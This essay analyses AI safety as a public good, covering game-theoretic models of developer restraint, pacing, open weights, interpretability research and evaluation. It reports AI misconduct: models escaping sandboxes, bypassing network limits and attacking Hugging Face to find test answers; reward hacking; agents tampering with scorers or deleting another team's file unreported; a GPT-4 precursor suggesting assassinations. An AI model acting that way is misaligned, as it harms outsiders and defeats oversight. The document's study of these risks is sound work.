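If three developers could each build a level 10 model, but one stops 4 levels short, another stops 2 levels short and the third doesn't hold back, the world still gets a level 10 model, just as it would if nobody had held back. Barrett's mutual-restraint type doesn't specify whether one violator undoes everyone else's restraint or only subtracts from it, but here one violator undoes all of it.

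But the danger may not depend only on the most capable model. If each company that trains a dangerous system runs its own separate risk of losing control of it, a second company adds to the total risk. Restraint then looks more like a summation problem, because each company that holds back lowers the total risk whatever the others do.

Restraint also differs from dyke-building because a developer that holds back less than its rivals gets the best product. In the basic weakest-link model, an actor that does less than the others gains only some saved effort, which is worth less than the safety it loses.

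### Two players with a button

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models the choice as a game between two players who each have a button. Pressing it starts recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better AI system, which then builds a better one still. A player who presses gains 1, and a running process does expected damage r to both players alike. Conitzer first assumes that the risks add up, so that two processes do damage of 2r, and then that two processes are no more dangerous than one. These are one player's payoffs:

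| What happens | Risks add up, r = 1/4 | Risks add up, r = 3/4 | Risks add up, r = 3/2 | Risks don't add up, r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both press | 0.50 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −0.50 |
| Only this player presses | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Only the other presses | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Neither presses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At r = 1/4, both players are better off if both press. At r = 3/4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by pressing, whatever the other does, but if both press they each get −0.50, whereas they would get 0 if both held back. At r = 3/2, if the risks add up, pressing lowers the presser's own payoff by half a unit, so even a selfish player holds back.

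The last column is the weakest-link case, because one player's restraint achieves nothing once the other has pressed. Neither player wants to press if the other holds back. But if the other presses, pressing too improves a player's payoff from −1.50 to −0.50. Both holding back and both pressing are therefore equilibria.

Conitzer compares this to two people sharing a duplex house that may contain extremely flammable materials. If it does, one candle will burn the whole house down. Both neighbours like candles. Neither would light one if they lived there alone, but someone whose neighbour lights them anyway may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer suggests the neighbours could get into this situation by habit, if they had always lit tiny, harmless candles and carried on when the shops began to sell only huge ones.

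Conitzer expects the truth to lie between the two extremes. If a second process adds a share s of the first one's damage, the game changes with r as follows:

| | Risks add up fully (s = 1) | Half adds up (s = 0.5) | Risks don't add up (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain if both press | r below 0.5 | r below 0.67 | r below 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | r from 0.5 to 1 | r from 0.67 to 1 | Never |
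| Two equilibria | Never | r from 1 to 2 | r above 1 |
| Holding back is always best | r above 1 | r above 2 | Never |

So if restraint is strictly weakest-link, this game is never a prisoner's dilemma, although many people describe the AI race as one. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists five conditions for this kind of coordination failure and finds that AI development meets all five. One condition is that defecting pays more whatever the others do. In Conitzer's game, that condition fails once r exceeds 1, and most of the people Conitzer met at an AI safety event in October would put r well above 1.

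Because there are two equilibria, each player has to decide whether to trust the others to hold back. If the risks aren't additive, holding back is the better choice only when the chance that all the others hold back is above 1/r. At r = 3/2, a player needs to be 67% confident that a single rival will hold back, or 90% confident in each of four rivals. At r = 10, those figures fall to 10% and 56%. Restraint therefore requires less trust when the danger is greater, provided that everyone agrees about the danger.

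They don't agree about r, though. If one player believes that r is only 1/2, it will press whatever the other does. A second player who believes that r is 3/2 then does best by pressing too, so the less worried player's belief determines what both do. Conitzer's main conclusion is that nobody yet understands the risks of recursive self-improvement, and if that is right, we should expect wide disagreement about r.

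### Racing ahead of safety

Conitzer's players choose once, but real developers can speed up, slow down and react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

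While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the hazard rate λ stays level or rises with the distance between the leading firm and the threshold. If firm i has capability Aᵢ and its rival has Aⱼ, firm i earns profits at the rate:

e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where α > β > 0

A firm's own progress therefore raises its profits by more than its rival's progress lowers them. The firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

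The results are simplest when the hazard rate, λ, is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) a year than if both move at the speed of safety, but they face the hazard. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing pays more than pacing and permanent pacing can't last. A firm that is ahead of a rival that always races can slow to the speed of safety, which gives up growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard for a while. Slowing down is worthwhile for that firm if λ is above (1 − g)α.

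Suppose a year of racing multiplies a firm's own profits by about 2.7 and cuts its rival's by 45% (α = 1 and β = 0.6), developing safely means moving at half the top speed, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.5 a year. The cutoffs are then hazard rates of 0.2 and 0.5.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Chance of disaster in a year | What can last | Longest secrecy that pacing survives |
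|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | Only racing | None |
| 0.25 | 22% | Racing or pacing | 7 months |
| 0.30 | 26% | Racing or pacing | 14 months |
| 0.60 | 45% | Only pacing | Any length |

It is alarming that two well-informed firms would keep racing at a 10% yearly risk of losing everything. The numbers are invented, but both cutoffs rise in proportion to how strongly profits respond to capability, and in AI profits respond strongly.

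When pacing lasts, the leader stops at or above the threshold until the follower catches up, and then both advance at the same rate as safety. In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what the rival does next, and the leader may well refuse to stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that never will gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing straight away. The difference is about 1.5%, but it is enough to make racing the better choice. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader races forever because waiting for safety would take too long, so pacing is easier to start early.

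The pacing-only result also depends on one firm being ahead. Two firms that are exactly level are in the same situation as in the flammable house example. If one of them races, the most capable model advances just as fast whether or not the other slows down, so neither gains by slowing alone, however high the risk. A firm can make everyone safer by slowing alone only if it is in the lead, and only until the next firm catches up.

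Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, one cutoff falls from 0.2 to 0.04 and the other from 0.5 to 0.1, because the firms give up much less growth by keeping to the threshold.

The last column of the table covers hidden capabilities. Frontier developers use new models internally before they release them, so a firm can race for some time before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay L between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. The threat that the rival will race once it finds out deters cheating, but by then the cheat has a lead of L × (1 − g), which it keeps. At a hazard rate of 0.25, pacing can't last if firms can hide their progress for more than about seven months.

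Letting outsiders see internal progress would shorten that delay. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give "embedded evaluators" roughly the access its own employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Political scientist Dave Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the penalty is a rival's return to racing, so evaluators could help without a regulator. But rivals have to believe what the evaluators report, and the threat doesn't deter a firm that doesn't mind racing.

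### Five careful actors

Even developers with no interest in profit might not hold back enough. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. If each relies on their own judgement, the group takes the step more often than it should, because only one person needs to overestimate the benefits.

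Suppose five developers each have a model that would be dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers it is 65%. To get the risk for a group of five down to 10%, each developer would have to cut its error rate to about 2%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the published version of the same paper, proposes a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. The table shows what the five developers would gain and lose by requiring more agreement, if each also has a 10% chance of misjudging a harmless release as dangerous.

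| Who has to judge the release safe | Chance that a dangerous release goes ahead | Chance that they block a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving everyone a veto therefore just reverses the problem. A majority vote does far better on both counts, but AI developers have no such vote, and it would work only if the losing side accepted the result.

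The 41% figure may be too high. Developers run similar tests and read the same research, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors overlapped completely, the figure would be 10%. Sensible actors would also allow for the curse, and *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that actors who take account of their own fallibility largely escape it. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a release is safe and then judges it safe, which makes it 90% confident. If it learned that the four others had all judged the release dangerous, its confidence should fall to about 0.1%.

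This correction probably works badly among AI developers. A company may keep its weights private because it thinks they are dangerous, or just because it wants to sell access to the model. Other developers can't easily tell which, so its decision not to publish gives them little evidence about safety.

### Publishing the weights

Declining to publish weights fits the weakest-link rule better than any other form of restraint. A single release, like a theft, makes the model permanently available to everyone. Only the most capable open-weight model matters, so publishing one no better than those already available adds little danger. But publishing one at the frontier would undo every other developer's restrictions on access at once.

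AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. With a gap of that size, a developer's limit on access to a dangerous new capability may last only about half a year. It will last longer only if every developer of open-weight models separately decides to withhold its most capable ones.

The benefits of openness follow the best-shot rule. One good open model can serve a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company, a researcher who needs to examine the weights, and a country that fears losing access to American services. It also prevents a few companies from deciding who may use the technology. Because a single willing developer can supply all of this, a misguided one can also cause harm alone. People who disagree about open weights can therefore agree on the aggregation technology and disagree only about whether a given release would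 do more good than harm.

Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone in general. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. It argues that people who went ahead without everyone's approval have often turned out to be right, and that a rule against doing so would have done a lot of harm.

History is a weaker guide for weights that could help someone cause a catastrophe, since the harm from one mistake could outweigh the benefits of many good releases. But few open-weight models so far have come close to being that dangerous. As a compromise, a developer could first sell access through its own servers, where it can cut users off, and publish the weights some months later if nothing has gone badly wrong. This delays the benefits of openness and works only if the most impatient developer does it too.

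### The pauses of 2026

Dasdan wrote at the end of 2025 that voluntary pauses fail to materialise. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and shifted resources towards safety, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The headline *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) suggests that the model then carried out a cyberattack.

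In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, although agreement could be hard to reach (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). On September 20, before any such agreement, another OpenAI agent bypassed its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models, though customers could still use ChatGPT, and said it might have to pause again (北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026).

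Anthropic followed on November 30. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training it.

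These decisions count against the simplest prisoner's dilemma, in which no developer ever holds back alone. They are weaker evidence that developers will give up much for other people's safety. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed failures in its own systems, which it had good reasons of its own to fix. Anthropic's delay looks more like a contribution to a public good, but its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to cost the company much.

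The benefit to everyone else was probably small as well. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Waiting periods would cause longer delays. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long they would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

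| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 14 days for every new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| Wait of 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The effects are modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures all come from one model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

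Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. His description and Lifland's can both be right, since Amodei was measuring what Anthropic might lose to its competitors and Lifland was measuring what the world gains. A developer that slows down alone can give up much of its lead and still hardly delay the danger.

The gaps between developers also limit what a longer pause could achieve. If the leader stops and nobody else does, the frontier stands still only until the second developer catches up, which takes a few months at most. If every American developer stops, the limit is the American lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Any delay beyond that requires Chinese developers to hold back too. (This assumes that the others don't speed up or slow down in response.)

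The dispute over pacing therefore depends largely on how much time is needed. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. If so, American restraint could provide much of the time needed. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which would probably require an agreement with China. He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

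Olle Häggström, another critic, had compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

Amodei also expects restraint to spread by example, in what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. If he is right, a leader's restraint can also make the least restrained developers more careful. However, the evidence is Amodei's own account, and the effect should be weakest on developers that don't compete for the same staff and customers, such as those in China.

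### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Some critics suspect that the companies calling for restraint want to keep competitors out. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing it down. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doesn't think the industry can restrain itself. He notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut, which went ahead on November 19 and raised $81 billion.

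Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Anthropic also isn't alone in asking for a slowdown. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The statement says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Many signatories presumably own shares in their employers, so they aren't disinterested, but a plan to protect one company wouldn't need support from its rivals' staff.

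Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports each side. When a leader paces, the follower catches up and the leader loses its advantage. But in most of the range where racing and pacing can both last, the two firms earn more by pacing together than by racing. A regulator might reasonably wonder whether the firms were pacing for safety or acting as a cartel, and the model can't settle this because it has no customers or new entrants.

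How a limit affects competition depends on its design. If everyone has to slow down by the same amount, the current ranking stays the same and the leader benefits. A ceiling on capability that rises with progress in safety would let smaller developers catch up with the leaders but not overtake them. It would also interfere less with competition, because developers far below the frontier don't add to the danger when the most capable model determines it. Someone still has to decide how fast the ceiling rises, and Karpf's objection applies fully if the leading companies make that decision themselves.

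## Are interpretability and alignment research best-shot problems?

In the two-firm model of pacing, developers gave up less by waiting when safety research moved faster. Much of that research concerns alignment, making AI models pursue what their developers intend. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, and nobody can tell by looking at them why the model gave a particular answer. The two fields overlap because a model might behave well only while it is being watched. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that interpretability could help detect such deception.

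Every developer can use a published interpretability or alignment method without leaving less for the others. Blomquist and colleagues, who class some technical breakthroughs as best-shot problems, conclude that the world should concentrate resources on key technical challenges. That is good advice if the largest single effort determines the result, but in research it often doesn't.

### One big attempt or several?

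If one attempt to solve an alignment problem has a 20% chance of success, then five independent attempts have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one success. A single team with all five budgets would have to more than triple its chance of success to do as well.

Funding several teams helps more when they try different approaches. Suppose each approach has a 40% chance of being workable, and a team that tries a workable approach succeeds half the time, so each team has a 20% chance of success. If five teams all try the same approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 39%, because they all fail if the approach is unworkable. Spreading the same money over five unrelated approaches raises that chance to 67%.

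Uncertainty also changes the aggregation technology. Although only the best result matters, the chance of getting a good one depends on the total number of attempts, no matter who makes them. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^N, which has the same form as the chance of success in the two-actor example. In terms of effort, this kind of research is therefore a summation problem rather than a best-shot one.

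Free-riding also changes. Suppose five developers each value success at 10 and an attempt costs 1. The fourth attempt raises the chance of success by about 10 percentage points, which is worth just over 1 to the developer who pays for it. The fifth adds 8 points, worth 0.82, so nobody pays for it. The developers stop at four attempts in total, with a 59% chance of success, although eleven attempts, with a 91% chance, would be best for the group.

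Under a strict best-shot rule, one developer would do all the work. Here the four attempts can be split among the developers in any way, so we should expect several developers to do some research, but too little in total.

The advice to concentrate resources is sound for research that needs one large effort. For example, if an experiment requires training a frontier model and five laboratories each have a fifth of the necessary compute, none of them could run it alone.

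Extra attempts also help only if people can tell which ones succeeded. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of working, one failed attempt in ten looks like a success, and everyone adopts a method picked at random from those that seem to work. With five attempts, there is a 58% chance that they adopt a method that works and a 23% chance that they adopt one that doesn't. With one attempt, those chances are 20% and 8%. Guest and colleagues warn that alignment work can create a false sense of security, and in this example more research raises the chance of that as well as the chance of real success.

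### Do methods work on other developers' models?

A discovery can serve everyone only if it works on everyone's models. Circuit tracing, one of the best-known interpretability methods, is a good test because Anthropic researchers built it on their own company's models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in March 2025 with an 18-layer language model, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

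In this method, researchers first train a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, made up of "features" that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as the end of a plural noun. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way from the prompt to the answer. If the graph for an arithmetic question showed the model recalling a memorised answer, researchers would have reason to doubt the model's claim that it had worked the sum out.

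Anthropic later released an open-source library that draws these graphs for popular open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers the trained stand-ins for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Google's Gemma 2 2B, and a graph tool for Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues then reproduced and extended the work in a joint project between Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller organisations EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. So the method works on at least some models from other developers, and researchers at a direct competitor have helped check it.

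However, these models are small, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and Anthropic says that the graphs only partly reveal the steps a model took. Outsiders can't check how well the method works on the leading closed models, because it requires access to a model's internals. That may slowly change. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will get less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

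Even a method that works on every model takes effort to apply to each new one. Anyone can copy the method for circuit tracing, but the features found in one model don't simply carry over to the next, so someone has to train a new stand-in. *SharedSAE* (2026) cites earlier work which found that sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features, can learn different features even from the same data. It proposes a single dictionary of features for several language models. If that approach works well on large models, a developer with little money for safety could reuse much of what others have learned. EleutherAI has also written a training library that needs less computing power, which also helps such developers.

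Findings about alignment may carry over from one model to another less reliably than tools do. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI trained two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, on examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. It then tested them on 13 new types of exploit. When prompted to look for exploits, both models found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited the flaw in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in less than 5%.

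The same training therefore gave the two models a similar ability to cheat but very different tendencies to do so. Two models are too few to show how common this is, but a developer that reads about a successful treatment for cheating in a rival's model would be wise to test it on its own model too.

### Discovery and use

If discovery were the only obstacle, one developer's success should soon show up in everyone's models. A rough way to check this is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026 to publish results on 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and 20 models have results on it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

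*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test in more detail. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. One agent, assigned to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

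| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models in the test scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as developers of some of the worst performers. Z.ai and Moonshot are Chinese, but two closed American models did even worse, so neither openness nor nationality explains the ranking.

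The difference between Google's own models is the most relevant result for the best-shot label. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, although no patent or trade secret prevented Google from applying the same knowledge to both. Knowledge inside a company evidently doesn't guarantee similar results across its products.

Part of the explanation may be that Google learned something between the two generations. Anthropic's improvement from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5 would fit that. But Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon, which Gray Swan dates only six days later, so age can't be the full explanation.

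The tracker measures behaviour and can't show what caused it. A developer with a high score may not know how to prevent cheating, or may know how but have decided it would cost too much or delay a release. Its training may also have rewarded cheating more often. A low score is just as hard to interpret, since a model may cheat less because it can easily do the task properly. To separate these causes, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with and without a particular safety method.

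Small gaps in the table may also be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Neon is uncertain, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance. Rankings vary between tests. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

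Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the industry. It sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks, though it says it pays for the public tests itself. AISI measures cheating separately, using an automated monitor that reads an agent's full reasoning and actions. AISI defines cheating as going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule, and treats its figures as minimums because the monitor can miss cases. Its definition differs enough from Gray Swan's that the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

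Whether a model's cheating is a public-goods problem depends on who it harms. If an agent deletes its own customer's files, that customer bears most of the loss and can switch to another product, so this is hardly a public-goods problem. But agents can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sealed-off environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. Preventing this kind of harm follows the summation rule if the harm grows with the number of incidents, but is much closer to a weakest-link problem if a single incident could be catastrophic.

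The least aligned models matter most in both cases. Suppose people used Astra, Fable 5.2, Neon, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash equally often. The average cheating rate would be 25%. Reducing Flash's rate to Neon's would lower the average by 11 percentage points, while eliminating Astra's remaining cheating would lower it by less than 0.2. So even under summation, if known methods work on the worst models, applying them there would do far more good than further improving the best ones.

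### Who does the research?

The strict best-shot model predicts a single contributor, with everyone else free-riding. Public data on what each developer or country spends on safety research is too thin to test this properly. The best evidence is which organisations publish, and it points to many contributors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey of the field's unsolved problems, has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, smaller organisations such as Apollo Research and FAR.AI, and universities such as Harvard and MIT.

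Others have added to the same tools. Neuronpedia's 2026 updates include a viewer for a model that OpenAI designed to be easier to interpret, support for components trained by researchers at Meta, and an extension of circuit tracing by OpenMOSS, a Chinese research group. Another contributor wrote software for repeating published interpretability experiments. Repeating experiments helps people avoid adopting methods that only seem to work, though it may not lead to new discoveries.

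Chinese institutions also contribute to other parts of safety research. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests for dangers such as models that copy themselves to escape control, and proposes ways to reduce these dangers, including a method for fixing security flaws more reliably. Developers that publish weights contribute too, since outside researchers depend on open models from companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba. Open weights make it harder to restrict access to dangerous abilities, but they let far more people attempt safety research.

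This pattern fits the repeated-attempts example better than a strict best-shot problem. But it doesn't show that developers do enough research in total, because in that example several developers can contribute and still make only four attempts when eleven would be desirable. A list of authors also doesn't show who is free-riding, since a developer that publishes nothing may still do a lot of private research.

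Developers also have a selfish reason to do some of this work. Guest and colleagues stress that a model that does what its developer intends is a better product. Customers will pay more, for example, for an agent that doesn't delete other people's files. Guest and colleagues conclude that governments and charities should favour alignment work that reduces large-scale risks over work that mainly makes products more useful, because companies will probably pay for the product work anyway.

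The repeated-attempts example shows how public money can be wasted. If a government pays for two attempts, the five developers pay for only two instead of four, so the total number of attempts doesn't change and the chance of success stays at 59%. To increase the total, the government would have to pay for more than four attempts or choose projects that the developers wouldn't have paid for at all. One such project might be developing a method for detecting a hidden goal that rarely affects everyday use.

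The same commercial value is a reason to keep results secret. If a technique makes a developer's agents more reliable than anyone else's, publishing it gives that advantage away. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good could lead companies to invest less, because they might expect to pay for research and then have to share the results.

Developers may find it easier to publish how they measure alignment than how they achieve it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes the company's fixed tests, its monitoring during training and deployment, and its audits designed to provoke bad behaviour, along with the weaknesses of each. A rival can use this to find problems in its own models, but it still has to work out how to fix them.

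### When safety research improves capabilities

Blomquist and colleagues call a related difficulty the "safety-capability paradox". Safety measures often depend on advanced capabilities, and work on safety can make models more capable. They try to identify which safety work has this problem.

| Work they consider separable from capabilities | Work they consider closely tied to capabilities |
|---|---|
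| Tools that detect harmful content or discrimination | Alignment research that requires an advanced understanding of AI |
| Tests of safety properties | Evaluations that require sophisticated AI reasoning |
| Plans for responding to incidents, and documentation standards | Improvements in reliability |
| Tools for auditing and explaining a model's behaviour | Scalable oversight: ways of supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check unaided |
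| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | |

The division is useful but imprecise. Interpretability, for example, falls on both sides. Tools for explaining behaviour are in the separable group, and the report's closing advice also treats interpretability tools as separable. But its main example of the paradox is that better interpretability could enable riskier applications. Whether interpretability work raises capabilities probably depends on what it finds. A tool that reveals why a model lies may do little for its performance, but if it reveals why the model fails at long calculations, engineers can use it to build a stronger one.

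This entanglement can stop a developer from sharing a safety method even when sharing would reduce its own risk. Suppose a rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would cost each company 10. If the rival adopts a method that halves this risk, each company gains 0.5 in expectation. But if the method also improves the rival's product enough to take business worth 0.8 from the company that discovered it, sharing leaves the discoverer 0.3 worse off and the rival 1.3 better off. The two companies together would gain 1.0, but the discoverer has a reason to keep the method to itself.

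States face a similar choice and may give more weight to staying ahead. Blomquist and colleagues expect the leading AI powers to resist sharing advances that could confer a strategic advantage. They suggest using trusted intermediaries, or disclosing the principles of a method without its sensitive details. Countries with advanced AI outside the main rivalries could also develop and share safety methods, although the countries furthest ahead are currently competing with each other. Guest and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers could share risky findings only with groups working to reduce the dangers, perhaps through national AI safety institutes.

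If restricted sharing means that only two of the five teams in the repeated-attempts example learn of a promising result, fewer people can build on it or find a mistake in it. Restricted sharing therefore makes most sense for findings that would clearly speed up dangerous capabilities, and least sense for tests and incident plans. Companies may also use the word "safety" for ordinary capability research, a practice Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing". A funder that judges projects by their labels could then pay for work that speeds up the race.

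Alignment research can do harm even when it works as intended. Suppose releasing a model would bring 10 each to its developer and its customers, while a disaster would cost the world 100, of which the developer would bear 20. The developer will release the model once the risk is below 50%, but the release is good for the world only if the risk is below 20%. Research that cuts the risk from 60% to 30% therefore leads the developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back, at an expected net cost to the world of 10. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". They recommend rules that let a regulator block such a release, since further research would help only if it got the risk below 20%.

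A method that makes models obey people more reliably also helps people with bad intentions. Guest and colleagues cite a tester's account of an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When the tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named some. OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it, but anyone with the weights of a similar model can skip that step. The benefit of publishing alignment methods therefore depends partly on who can obtain powerful models.

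## Where does the science of evaluating AI models fit?

People have to test a model to tell whether an alignment method works or whether the model is too dangerous to release. Evaluation researchers design these tests and work out how far to trust the results. Some tests measure a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do when pushed to its limits, such as breaking into a network. Others measure its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, such as cheating on a task.

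The work has four stages, and each is closest to a different rule.

| Stage | Closest rule | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a good test | Best-shot | Everyone can use the best one |
| Agreeing on common measures | Coordination | People can compare results only if they measure in the same way |
| Building up results across languages, fields and models | Summation | Each new result adds to what people know |
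| Testing every dangerous model before use | Weakest-link | A single untested model could cause the disaster |

### Good tests wear out

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine government institutes tested AI agents together in 2025. Most of the tasks for the part on fraud and leaks of private information came from seven public test sets that other researchers had written. The institutes rewrote many of these tasks, for example by turning "how can I do this?" into an order to do it, but they didn't have to start from scratch. AISI likewise gives away much of its testing software.

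One person can also fix a flawed test for everyone who uses it. In a public set of hacking puzzles that the institutes used, the instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py. That mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

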